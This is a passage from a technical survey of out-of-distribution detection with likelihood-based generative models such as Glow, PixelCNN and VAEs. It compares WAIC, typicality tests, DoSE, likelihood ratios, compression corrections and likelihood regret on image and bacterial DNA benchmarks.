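| CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 |

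The perfect result on SVHN puzzled Choi and colleagues, who wrote that WAIC should not work. In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from where nearly all samples fall, and penalizing disagreement between models does not address this problem of typicality. When they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to Gaussian data, WAIC was still highest at the center, where samples almost never occur. They tentatively suggested that WAIC succeeded on SVHN because the likelihood a model assigns to a house number depends heavily on the model's starting point and settings.

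The following year, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with five Glow models of their own and could not (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019). The WAIC scores of the SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher, so they could not use the score to identify SVHN as the new dataset. They had trained with a different optimizer from the original and without early stopping, but changing either made no difference.

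The results may have differed so much because WAIC subtracts a variance, which grows with the square of the disagreement between models, from an average of log-likelihoods. In natural-log units, the gap of 3,300 bits is about 2,290. If five models agreed closely on CIFAR-10 photographs, a standard deviation of 48 on house numbers would cancel that gap, since 48² is 2,304. A standard deviation of 48 is less than 1% of the average log-likelihood of a house number. Modest differences in how much the models disagree could therefore determine whether WAIC separates the datasets perfectly or not at all.

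Alemi later co-wrote *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020), which says that WAIC does not address the problem with likelihoods in high dimensions and may be unreliable in broader use. Given the failed replication, an operator would need to test WAIC on their own models before relying on it to catch house numbers.

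## Testing whether an input is typical instead of likely

WAIC fails even on a simple Gaussian because the densest point of a distribution can be far from nearly all of its samples. An input can therefore be atypical because its likelihood is either too high or too low.

### Where a Gaussian's samples lie

Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density depends only on the distance r from the center:

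log p(x) = −(3,072/2) log 2π − r²/2

The density is highest at the center, where r is 0. But r² is the sum of 3,072 squared values that each average 1, so it averages 3,072. This means r is usually close to √3,072, or about 55, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell between about 53 and 58 from the center, called the Gaussian annulus. Fewer than one in a hundred trillion lies within 50 of the center, even though the log-density at the center is higher than that of an average sample by 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (natural-log units), or about 2,200 bits.

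The samples almost never fall near the center because probability is density times volume, and there is very little volume there. Doubling the radius of a thin shell multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁷¹. Up to a radius of about 55, the volume grows faster than the density falls.

### The typical set

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but so many sequences have about 600 heads that nearly every run of 1,000 tosses produces one of them.

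Information theory calls such sequences typical. The entropy H of a distribution is the average negative log-likelihood of its own samples. A sequence of N independent draws belongs to the typical set if its average negative log-likelihood is within a small tolerance ε of the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) ≤ H + ε

As N grows, the average converges to H, so the typical set comes to contain almost all of the probability. For a single draw from the Gaussian above, the condition becomes ½ |r² − 3,072| ≤ ε. The negative log-likelihood at the center is 1,536 nats below the entropy, while its standard deviation across samples is only 39 nats.

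*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) conjectures that Glow, when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gives house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs because a model's most likely inputs can differ from its typical ones. Its evidence is that images sampled from the trained model never look like house numbers. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the higher likelihood to errors in the models instead.

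### A test for batches of images

Nobody can work out the typical set of a deep generative model directly, but its definition needs only likelihoods and an entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues turn it into a test for a batch of M images:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training images. This is the estimate of the entropy.
2. Take 5,000 familiar images that the model did not train on, and draw 50 batches of M images from them with replacement (a bootstrap). For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
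3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances, which with 50 batches is close to the largest.
4. Compute the same distance for the new batch, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The definition uses the entropy of the model's own samples, but estimating it from training images worked better. With Glow trained on ImageNet, the test flagged 78% of two-image SVHN batches when the estimate came from training images and 29% when it came from samples. In practice, the test therefore checks whether a batch has about the same average likelihood as the training set, which is not quite the same as checking whether it belongs to the model's typical set.

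These are the shares of new batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST contains letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training data | New inputs | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
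| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test flagged at most 5% of familiar batches. Larger batches help because averaging 25 images cuts the random variation to a fifth, while the difference between the two datasets stays the same.

If the difference is close to zero, larger batches hardly help. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each batch. With Glow trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR average was even closer to the entropy estimate than the average for new faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR photographs would also have rejected the faces.

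In the NotMNIST rows, the test's success depends heavily on the model. Under PixelCNN, the likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly, but under the VAE, two letters were nearly always enough to tell them from clothing. PixelCNN did contain information that could separate letters from clothing, but reducing each image to a single likelihood discarded it. A different test, which compares how the log-likelihood changes as each pixel changes, flagged every batch of ten letters.

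### Why single images matter

Choi and colleagues say that a trained model usually receives one input, which may or may not come from the training distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that deployed systems often process inputs in batches for efficiency, but such a batch could contain images from many sources. In a batch of 24 CIFAR-10 photographs and one house number, the house number would shift the average likelihood by only one twenty-fifth of the gap between the datasets, and flagging the batch would not show which image was responsible.

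A batch can also be atypical even when every image in it is familiar. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example of a large batch of handwritten 1s, which should count as new for a model of all ten digits. Flagging such a batch makes sense for detecting a change in the incoming data, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to trust the classifier's answer on a single digit.

The paper's appendix plots results for every batch size from 1 to 150. The paper highlights ImageNet photographs tested under a model trained on SVHN, where detection was nearly perfect with one image. However, an ordinary likelihood threshold also works well on that pair of datasets.

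A bound from Morningstar and colleagues helps explain why single images are harder. Let p be the true distribution of familiar inputs, q the model and s the batch size. The share of familiar batches that fall outside the typical set is at most

(KL(p, q)² + Var(log q) / s) / ε²

KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits, and Var(log q) is the variance of the log-likelihood over familiar inputs. Better training can reduce the first term, and larger batches reduce the second, but with one image the full variance remains. Widening the tolerance ε would avoid false alarms, but it would also accept more new images.

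Morningstar and colleagues tested typicality on single images, scoring each image by how far its likelihood was from the training average. The table gives AUROC for Glow models. The last column shows their own method, density of states estimation (DoSE).

| Trained on | New inputs | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
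| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 |

Typicality corrects most of the inversion on house numbers. Even with an AUROC of 0.870, it can still miss many house-number images when the threshold allows few false alarms, as the 42% for batches of two suggests. Where likelihood already worked, typicality did slightly worse, probably because it also penalizes familiar images with unusually high likelihoods.

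### Scoring several statistics at once

DoSE addresses the case where two datasets have the same likelihoods. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, and different pairs of terms can add up to the same total. Suppose familiar faces have a Gaussian term near −4,000 and a volume term near 9,000, while a new photograph has −5,000 and 10,000. The log-likelihood is about 5,000 in both cases, but either term alone would distinguish the new photograph from the familiar faces.

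The method computes the log-likelihood and its two terms for every training image, then fits a smooth curve to the distribution of each of these three statistics. To score a new image, it takes the density from each curve and adds the logarithms. The method's name comes from the density of states in statistical physics, which is the number of configurations of a system that share a given value of a quantity such as energy.

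Nalisnick and colleagues called the overlap between CelebA and CIFAR a fundamental limitation of using likelihoods. Morningstar and colleagues showed that plotting the two terms separately makes CIFAR-10 easy to distinguish from faces, which raised AUROC from 0.634 to 0.861. Adding the three scores treats the statistics as independent, but they aren't, because one is the sum of the other two. Scoring them jointly with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, gave an AUROC of 0.949.

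Neither version helped much on CIFAR-100, where the joint one reached only 0.571. Using more statistics can recover information lost in the total, but only if the new images differ from the familiar ones in at least one of those statistics.

### Typicality depends on the coordinates

Whether an input is typical also depends on how we represent it. If we replace each of the 3,072 values in the standard Gaussian example with its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1, no information is lost, but the density becomes 1 everywhere. Every point then has exactly the average log-likelihood and so counts as perfectly typical. This includes the old center, where every percentile is 0.5, which was 39 standard deviations from typical before the change.

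A flow represents an image in two ways, as pixel values and as a list z that should look Gaussian. The test above uses likelihoods in pixel space. Nalisnick and colleagues also measured how far z lies from the Gaussian annulus, adapting a method from Choi and colleagues. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this method flagged none of the SVHN batches, even with 25 images in each.

The threshold may have been part of the problem. The annulus method flagged a batch if its average distance from the annulus exceeded the fourth root of the dimension, which is about 7.4 for these images. That is ten times the standard deviation of the radius of a true Gaussian sample. But a tighter threshold would flag more familiar batches, because flows do not map familiar images exactly to a Gaussian. On grayscale images, the method already flagged too many familiar batches.

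Distance from the annulus also depends only on the length of z. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, give the example of the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has exactly the typical length in five dimensions. They call its first value extremely improbable, although about one draw in 40 is at least that far from zero. The example is much stronger in 3,072 dimensions, where a vector with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has the typical length, but a standard Gaussian would essentially never produce it.

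### The need for an independent sequence

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, question whether the idea applies to single images. Samples from the Gaussian lie in a thin shell because their 3,072 values are independent, so the random variations average out. The pixel values of a photograph depend on one another, so the log-likelihoods of photographs may not cluster tightly around their average. To use the argument on one image, we would first have to turn it into a sequence of independent values. A perfect flow would do this, but learning one may require much more data than learning to generate convincing pictures.

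Wang and colleagues therefore test for a weaker property. They use a model to predict each pixel value from the ones before it, subtract the prediction and rescale what is left. For familiar images and a good model, these residuals should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. For new images, the model's predictions miss some of the structure, and it remains in the residuals. The score is

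Q = d × Σ ρ_l²

where d is the number of values and ρ_l is the correlation between residuals that are l places apart. The sum includes only the gaps that correspond to moving straight up or down in the image.

Checking the residuals for correlation can catch inputs that a typicality test misses. Suppose the residuals alternate between two values whose squares add up to 2. The average square is exactly 1, as it should be for a typical sequence, but residuals two places apart are perfectly correlated.

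The comparison used single images, with both deep models that predict one pixel value at a time and a plain multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. "Two-sided" means the distance between an image's likelihood and the median likelihood of familiar images, which is a form of typicality test. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Model | Familiar | New | Likelihood | Two-sided | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
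| Deep | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Deep | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Deep | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The plain Gaussian inverts the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN even more strongly than the deep model does, so the inversion is not unique to deep networks. The Gaussian also works well with the white-noise test, which suggests that these datasets differ in simple correlations between pixels and a detector can separate them without recognizing what the images show.

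To make those differences less useful, Wang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 after removing vehicles and all animals except insects. With the deep pixel-by-pixel model, the two-sided test scored 0.57 and the white-noise test 0.58. The white-noise test scored as high as 0.84 when applied to what a VAE failed to reconstruct.

A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) objected that typicality could still work in practice when values aren't independent, and noted that the theory behind the white-noise test also assumes independence. The results support the first point, since the two-sided test did much better than likelihood on house numbers, but without independence there is no general reason to expect the same result on other data.

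### Treating one image as thousands of samples

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) also maps images to Gaussian noise, but examines more than the length of the resulting vector. It uses a continuous normalizing flow, in which a network gives every point a velocity and noise moves gradually along these velocities until it becomes an image. Running the flow backward turns an image into noise.

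If the image is familiar and the flow is accurate, the resulting 3,072 values should look like 3,072 independent draws from one bell curve. A single image therefore provides enough values for a statistical test. Bomatter and colleagues compute two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the values departs from a bell curve. It would catch the vector with one huge value and thousands of zeros.
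- The second is the standard deviation of the power spectrum divided by its mean. The power spectrum gives the strength of repeating patterns at each frequency, and for white noise the ratio is about 1. Repeating patterns raise it, so it would catch the sequence that repeats two values.

They convert each statistic to a percentile among familiar images and use the larger percentile as the score. Here is how it compares with the earlier methods, all applied to the same flows:

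| Trained on | New inputs | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

On the corrupted photographs in CIFAR-10-C, the noise test averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for typicality.

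DoSE separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA almost perfectly in Morningstar and colleagues' experiments but did worse than chance in Bomatter and colleagues'. The two groups used different models, and image preparation may also matter. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to match CIFAR-10. They cite another method whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces.

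In the SVHN comparison, the typicality test ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most unusual images. This fits Wang and colleagues' concern, because the likelihoods of familiar images were too spread out for distance from the average to work well. The noise test ranked some house numbers among its most unusual images, but it also wrongly flagged some CIFAR-10 photographs with large areas of constant color. The flow did not turn those areas into Gaussian noise, even though it had trained on such images.

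Bomatter and colleagues also prove that calibrating the score on familiar images controls the false alarm rate even if the flow is inaccurate, though an inaccurate flow would miss more new inputs. The same kind of calibration would work for a likelihood or typicality score, so this guarantee is useful but not a reason to prefer their method.

### Batches and the cost of an imperfect model

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also test inputs in batches, but use many probabilities for each input instead of a single likelihood. These come from a probabilistic circuit, a generative model that combines simple distributions through sums and products. Each node in the circuit computes the probability of some subset of the input values. The method averages the probabilities at many nodes over a batch and measures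 the distance between these averages and the ones the circuit predicts. For suitable circuits, the predicted averages and their covariances can be calculated exactly, which gives an approximate threshold without held-out data.

They tested it on five tabular datasets, treating one class as familiar and each of the others as new. The target false alarm rate was 5%.

| Batch size | New batches flagged, circuit | New batches flagged, typicality | False alarms, circuit | False alarms, typicality |
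|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 6.5% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 17.8% | 75.3% |

The circuit method flagged new data hardly more often than familiar data when given one input, but with ten inputs it performed far better than the typicality test. The comparison may understate how well the typicality test works, because the test's reference data were samples from the circuit, normally only as many as there were inputs in the batch. Nalisnick and colleagues had used the whole training set as reference data and found that samples from the model worked less well.

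False alarms rise with batch size because no circuit fits the data perfectly, and a larger batch makes the circuit's errors easier to detect. On handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the circuit method's false alarm rate for batches of 1,000 images was 17.8%. At the full 28 × 28 pixels, which are harder to model, it was 82.3%. Setting the threshold on held-out familiar images, as Nalisnick and colleagues did, would allow for these errors, but the circuit method is designed to avoid needing held-out data.

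## Likelihood ratios tested on clothing images and bacterial DNA

A typicality test compares an input's likelihood with the usual values for familiar inputs. Ren and colleagues instead compare it with the same input's likelihood under a second model. They developed the method for classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA. Such a classifier often receives sequences from bacteria that were unknown when it was trained.

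### Black pixels and the letters G and C

Ren and colleagues first trained a PixelCNN++ model on FashionMNIST. It showed the usual inversion, assigning higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (1.64 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.92), so a likelihood threshold had an AUROC of only 0.089. They then found that an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. A black pixel surrounded by black is easy to predict and takes few bits to encode, and digit images contain more black than clothing images do. The most likely clothing images were mostly sandals, and the most likely digits were 1s.

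A similar problem arises with DNA, a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T. Ren and colleagues modeled bacterial DNA with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one letter at a time and predicts the next. The likelihood it assigned to a sequence depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and tends to be similar in related groups. An unfamiliar bacterium can therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if its DNA has none of the patterns that characterize the training data.

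### Canceling the background

Suppose an input x consists of a background part x_B, such as the black area around a shirt, and a semantic part x_S, such as the shirt itself. If the two parts are independent, the log-likelihood under the trained model p_θ is a sum:

log p_θ(x) = log p_θ(x_B) + log p_θ(x_S)

In practice, it is hard to say which pixels or letters belong to which part. Ren and colleagues avoid the question by training a second model, p_θ₀, on corrupted copies of the same training data. With probability μ, they replace each pixel value or DNA letter with a random one. This should destroy most of the shapes and patterns but preserve general statistics. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

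LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

= [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)]

The method assumes that both models fit the background equally well, so the first bracket is close to zero. It also assumes that the trained model makes sharper predictions about the semantic part than the reference model does, so the second bracket is large for familiar inputs. A low score then suggests that the input is new.

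For example, suppose a picture of a shirt has 400 black pixels and 384 others, while a picture of a digit has 634 black pixels and 150 others. Each black pixel takes 0.5 bits to encode under both models. Each of the shirt's other pixels takes 5 bits under the trained model and 7 under the reference model. Each of the digit's other pixels takes 7 bits under both, because neither model was trained on digits.

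| Image | Bits, trained model | Bits, reference model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 200 + 1,920 = 2,120 | 200 + 2,688 = 2,888 | 768 |
| Digit | 317 + 1,050 = 1,367 | 317 + 1,050 = 1,367 | 0 |

The digit is more likely than the shirt by 753 bits, but the shirt has the higher ratio. The real experiment showed the same pattern, with ratios close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

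The first assumption cannot hold exactly, because corruption also affects the background. For clothing images, Ren and colleagues usually set μ to 0.3. Even a perfect model of the corrupted images would then give a pixel that should be black only a 70% probability of being black, which adds about 0.51 bits to the log ratio for each such pixel. In the example, this adds 205 bits for the shirt and 325 for the digit, which is too little to change their order. But an all-black image would gain about 400 bits, so it could look familiar despite containing no clothing.

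### Results on images and DNA

Ren and colleagues compared the likelihood ratio with several other scores. One of these, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a classifier's features for an input are from those of the nearest familiar class. The figures in the table are AUROC values.

| Score | FashionMNIST vs. MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | Bacterial DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
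| WAIC, five models | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.628 |
| Classifier confidence | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |

The likelihood ratio corrected both inversions and had the best result on clothing and DNA, without class labels. The ensemble did slightly better on house numbers. WAIC failed again, this time with PixelCNN++ instead of Glow.

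The figures depend on details of the training. The reference models in the table also had a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Without this penalty, the clothing result was 0.973. Rescaling the pixel values before training lowered the clothing result from 0.994 to 0.936.

### Bacteria discovered after the cutoff year

For the DNA benchmark, Ren and colleagues sorted bacteria by genus, the level above species, and by the year each genus first appeared in a public genome database. They trained on ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Streptococcus*. They used sixty genera discovered from 2011 through 2015 for tuning, and another sixty discovered from 2016 onward as the unfamiliar inputs in the final test. The familiar test sequences also date from 2016 onward but come from the original ten genera. Every sequence is a fragment of 250 letters, a length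 that sequencing machines commonly produce.

The bacterial test is closer to real novelty than the image tests, in which researchers choose a second dataset that obviously differs from the first, because someone who trained a classifier before 2011 could not have included genera discovered later. The problem is also common in practice. Ren and colleagues cite estimates that 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown.

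The likelihood ratio raised AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, but it would still leave many errors. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate fell from 66% to 47%. One reason for the remaining errors is that the new genera are scattered among the old ones in the bacterial family tree, so many have close relatives in the training data. Detection was generally better for genera genetically more distant from the training data, with a correlation of 0.57. AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea* but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia*, one of the genera closest to the training data.

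Genetic closeness does not fully explain the result, because the ensemble of classifiers reached 0.866 on *Lelliottia*. On *Dietzia*, another close genus, the ratio scored 0.796 and the ensemble 0.306. The two methods seem to use different information, so combining them might improve detection. The short length of the fragments probably also limits any detector, since even a classifier trained on the ten familiar genera assigned only 82% of their fragments to the correct genus.

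### An image compressor as the second model

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the reference model with an ordinary lossless image compressor, such as PNG. If a compressor stores an image in L(x) bits, we can treat it as a model that gives the image a probability of 2^−L(x). The log ratio, in base 2, becomes

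LLR(x) = log₂ p_θ(x) + L(x)

With this correction, an image that is easy to compress needs a higher likelihood to count as familiar. Serrà and colleagues chose it because compressed size strongly predicts likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was −0.90 or stronger across a dozen datasets. When larger PNG files were counted as new, file size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 on SVHN, almost the same as Glow's 0.083.

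With FLIF, a more modern compressor, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN, from 0.621 to 0.863 on CelebA and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. These figures are somewhat inflated because the familiar images were the ones Glow had trained on. The same score distinguished CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, but a detector of new kinds of image should get 0.5 on that comparison.

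The user has to choose a compressor, although Serrà and colleagues call the score parameter-free. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, AUROC was 0.493 with JPEG2000, 0.841 with PNG and 0.997 with FLIF. The choice of compressor may also explain a result they attribute to model size. In one of their tables, AUROC on SVHN rises from 0.783 to 0.950 with a larger Glow model and PNG. But the larger model's results there are identical to the FLIF results in another table, where AUROC with PNG is only 0.787.

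*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the idea to diffusion models, whose likelihoods also depend strongly on image complexity.

### A model of general images

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) train the reference model on 80 Million Tiny Images. This model should learn what images have in common, so the ratio should reflect what is specific to the familiar ones. The same reference model can also serve for many sets of familiar images.

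The table shows AUROC for Glow models of the familiar images, first with likelihood alone and then with three different references.

| Familiar | New | Likelihood | PNG | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 | 0.183 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

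The last column directly tests the assumption that both models fit the background equally well. PixelCNN++ is a better model than Glow, but its advantage is much larger on CIFAR photographs than on house numbers (SVHN). Subtracting its log-likelihood from Glow's therefore lowers the scores of the familiar photographs more than those of the house numbers, so a better reference model can make detection worse. When both models were PixelCNN++, AUROC on SVHN was 0.944.

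Schirrmeister and colleagues improved the results by also using the general images as outliers in training. They added a penalty that shrinks as the reference model's likelihood for a general image rises above the trained model's. This raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. The test may have been easier because the outliers and the CIFAR images share an origin, as with outlier exposure for classifiers.

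They also tested the method on brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as familiar and three others as new. AUROC was 0.533 for likelihood alone, 0.683 with the general-image reference and 0.783 with a reference trained on all four types of scan. The last reference's training data included the three new types, which an operator could not normally arrange.

### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, designed a score for VAEs. Training adjusts a VAE's encoder, which compresses images, and its decoder, which reconstructs them, to work well on average over the training images. Xiao and colleagues take one test image, adjust the encoder for that image alone over 100 steps, and leave the decoder fixed. Likelihood regret is the resulting improvement in the VAE's estimate of the log-likelihood:

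LR(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_θ(x)

Here a high score suggests a new input. The encoder should already be close to its best for a familiar image, so tuning it should help little. In effect, the reference model is the same VAE after it has adapted to the input being tested, so the method requires no corrupted data, compressor or outside images.

The table gives AUROC for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. "Noise ratio" is Ren and colleagues' method.

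| New inputs | Likelihood | Noise ratio | PNG correction | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.265 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.447 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.994 |
| Images of one color | 0.258 | 0.470 | 1.000 | 0.974 |

Regret was the only score that never failed badly, though it was not always the best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the noise ratio works poorly here because a VAE compresses each image into a short code without modeling every pixel in detail. The PNG correction fails on noise because it overcorrects. The much larger file size of noise outweighs the VAE's gap in log-likelihood between photographs and noise, which is only about a third of Glow's.

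Regret depends on limiting what the tuning can change. When Xiao and colleagues also tuned the decoder, AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195 because the VAE could then adapt to any single image, familiar or new.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, extend the idea to other models with a score called ROSE. It uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to estimate how much the model would improve if the training data included the test image. This takes one backward pass through the network instead of many tuning steps, and in their tests ROSE processed about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for regret. ROSE scored 0.940 on SVHN with Glow and 0.907 with a VAE, but only 0.526 on photographs of scenes with the VAE.

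### The second model as a guess about new inputs

When an input comes from one of two known distributions, the best test of which one produced it is a threshold on their likelihood ratio. In the methods above, the reference model replaces the unknown distribution of new inputs. Choosing a reference therefore means guessing what new inputs will look like, which is the main objection to likelihood ratios.

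In *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) argue that likelihood ratios help because the entropy of the incoming data cancels on average. They add that the reference model should fit the new data about as well as it fits the familiar data, or better. There is no obvious reason why a model trained on corrupted pictures of clothing would meet this condition for every kind of new image.

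Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ using examples of new inputs. These were NotMNIST letters for the clothing experiment, grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the house-number experiment, and bacteria discovered from 2011 through 2015 for the DNA experiment. They never tuned on the final test data, and they tuned the competing methods in the same way. The procedure is realistic for DNA because an operator in 2016 would have had the earlier discoveries. Tuning on familiar DNA sequences with 10% of their letters mutated led to the same settings, so the newly discovered bacteria were not necessary for tuning.

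The clothing experiment is less reassuring. Ren and colleagues tried nine combinations of μ and λ, and AUROC on the letter images in NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798. Even the best combination did far worse on letters than on digits, where it scored 0.994. They also tuned μ and λ without any real outliers, using clothing images with 2% of their pixels changed. The settings chosen this way scored 0.958 on digits but 0.414 on letters, which is worse than guessing.

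Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested the objection directly by changing the brightness of the new images. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10, used CelebA faces as the new images, and compared references trained on noisy and on blurred photographs:

| Corruption used for the reference | Faces at 0.2× brightness | Normal faces | Faces at 1.8× brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
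| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

Each reference detected faces at one extreme of brightness and failed almost completely at the other. VAEs are a hard case for this method, but the noise-trained reference also failed with Glow. With a Glow model of CIFAR-10, AUROC was 1.000 on random noise, 0.479 on house numbers, 0.002 on handwritten digits and 0.001 on images of one color. The last two results fit the earlier calculation for an all-black image, since a reference trained on noisy images assigns too little probability to smooth areas. Choi, Yoon and colleagues were promoting a rival score. Other settings might have given the ratio better results, but an operator could not have found them without knowing what the new images would look like.

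Correcting the likelihood can also do harm where it already worked. Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues tested such cases. Kim and Yoon later did, using the ResFlow model:

| Familiar | New | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.881 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 |
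| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 |

With digits as the familiar images, both corrections turned a nearly perfect detector into one worse than guessing. Clothing is more complex than digits, so a correction that favors complex images makes clothing look more familiar. The damage varies between models. On house numbers against CIFAR-10, the complexity correction barely hurt ResFlow's performance, but Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.518 when they applied it to Glow. Whether a correction helps depends partly on whether the new inputs are simpler or more complex than the familiar ones, which an operator usually does not know in advance.

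## Why simple images receive high likelihood

Adjusting for image complexity can fix a likelihood score, but it does not explain why a model trained on photographs gives higher likelihood to simpler images it has never seen. Later papers attribute this to how flows predict pixels, the entropy of the data, or the tiny volume that simple images occupy.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

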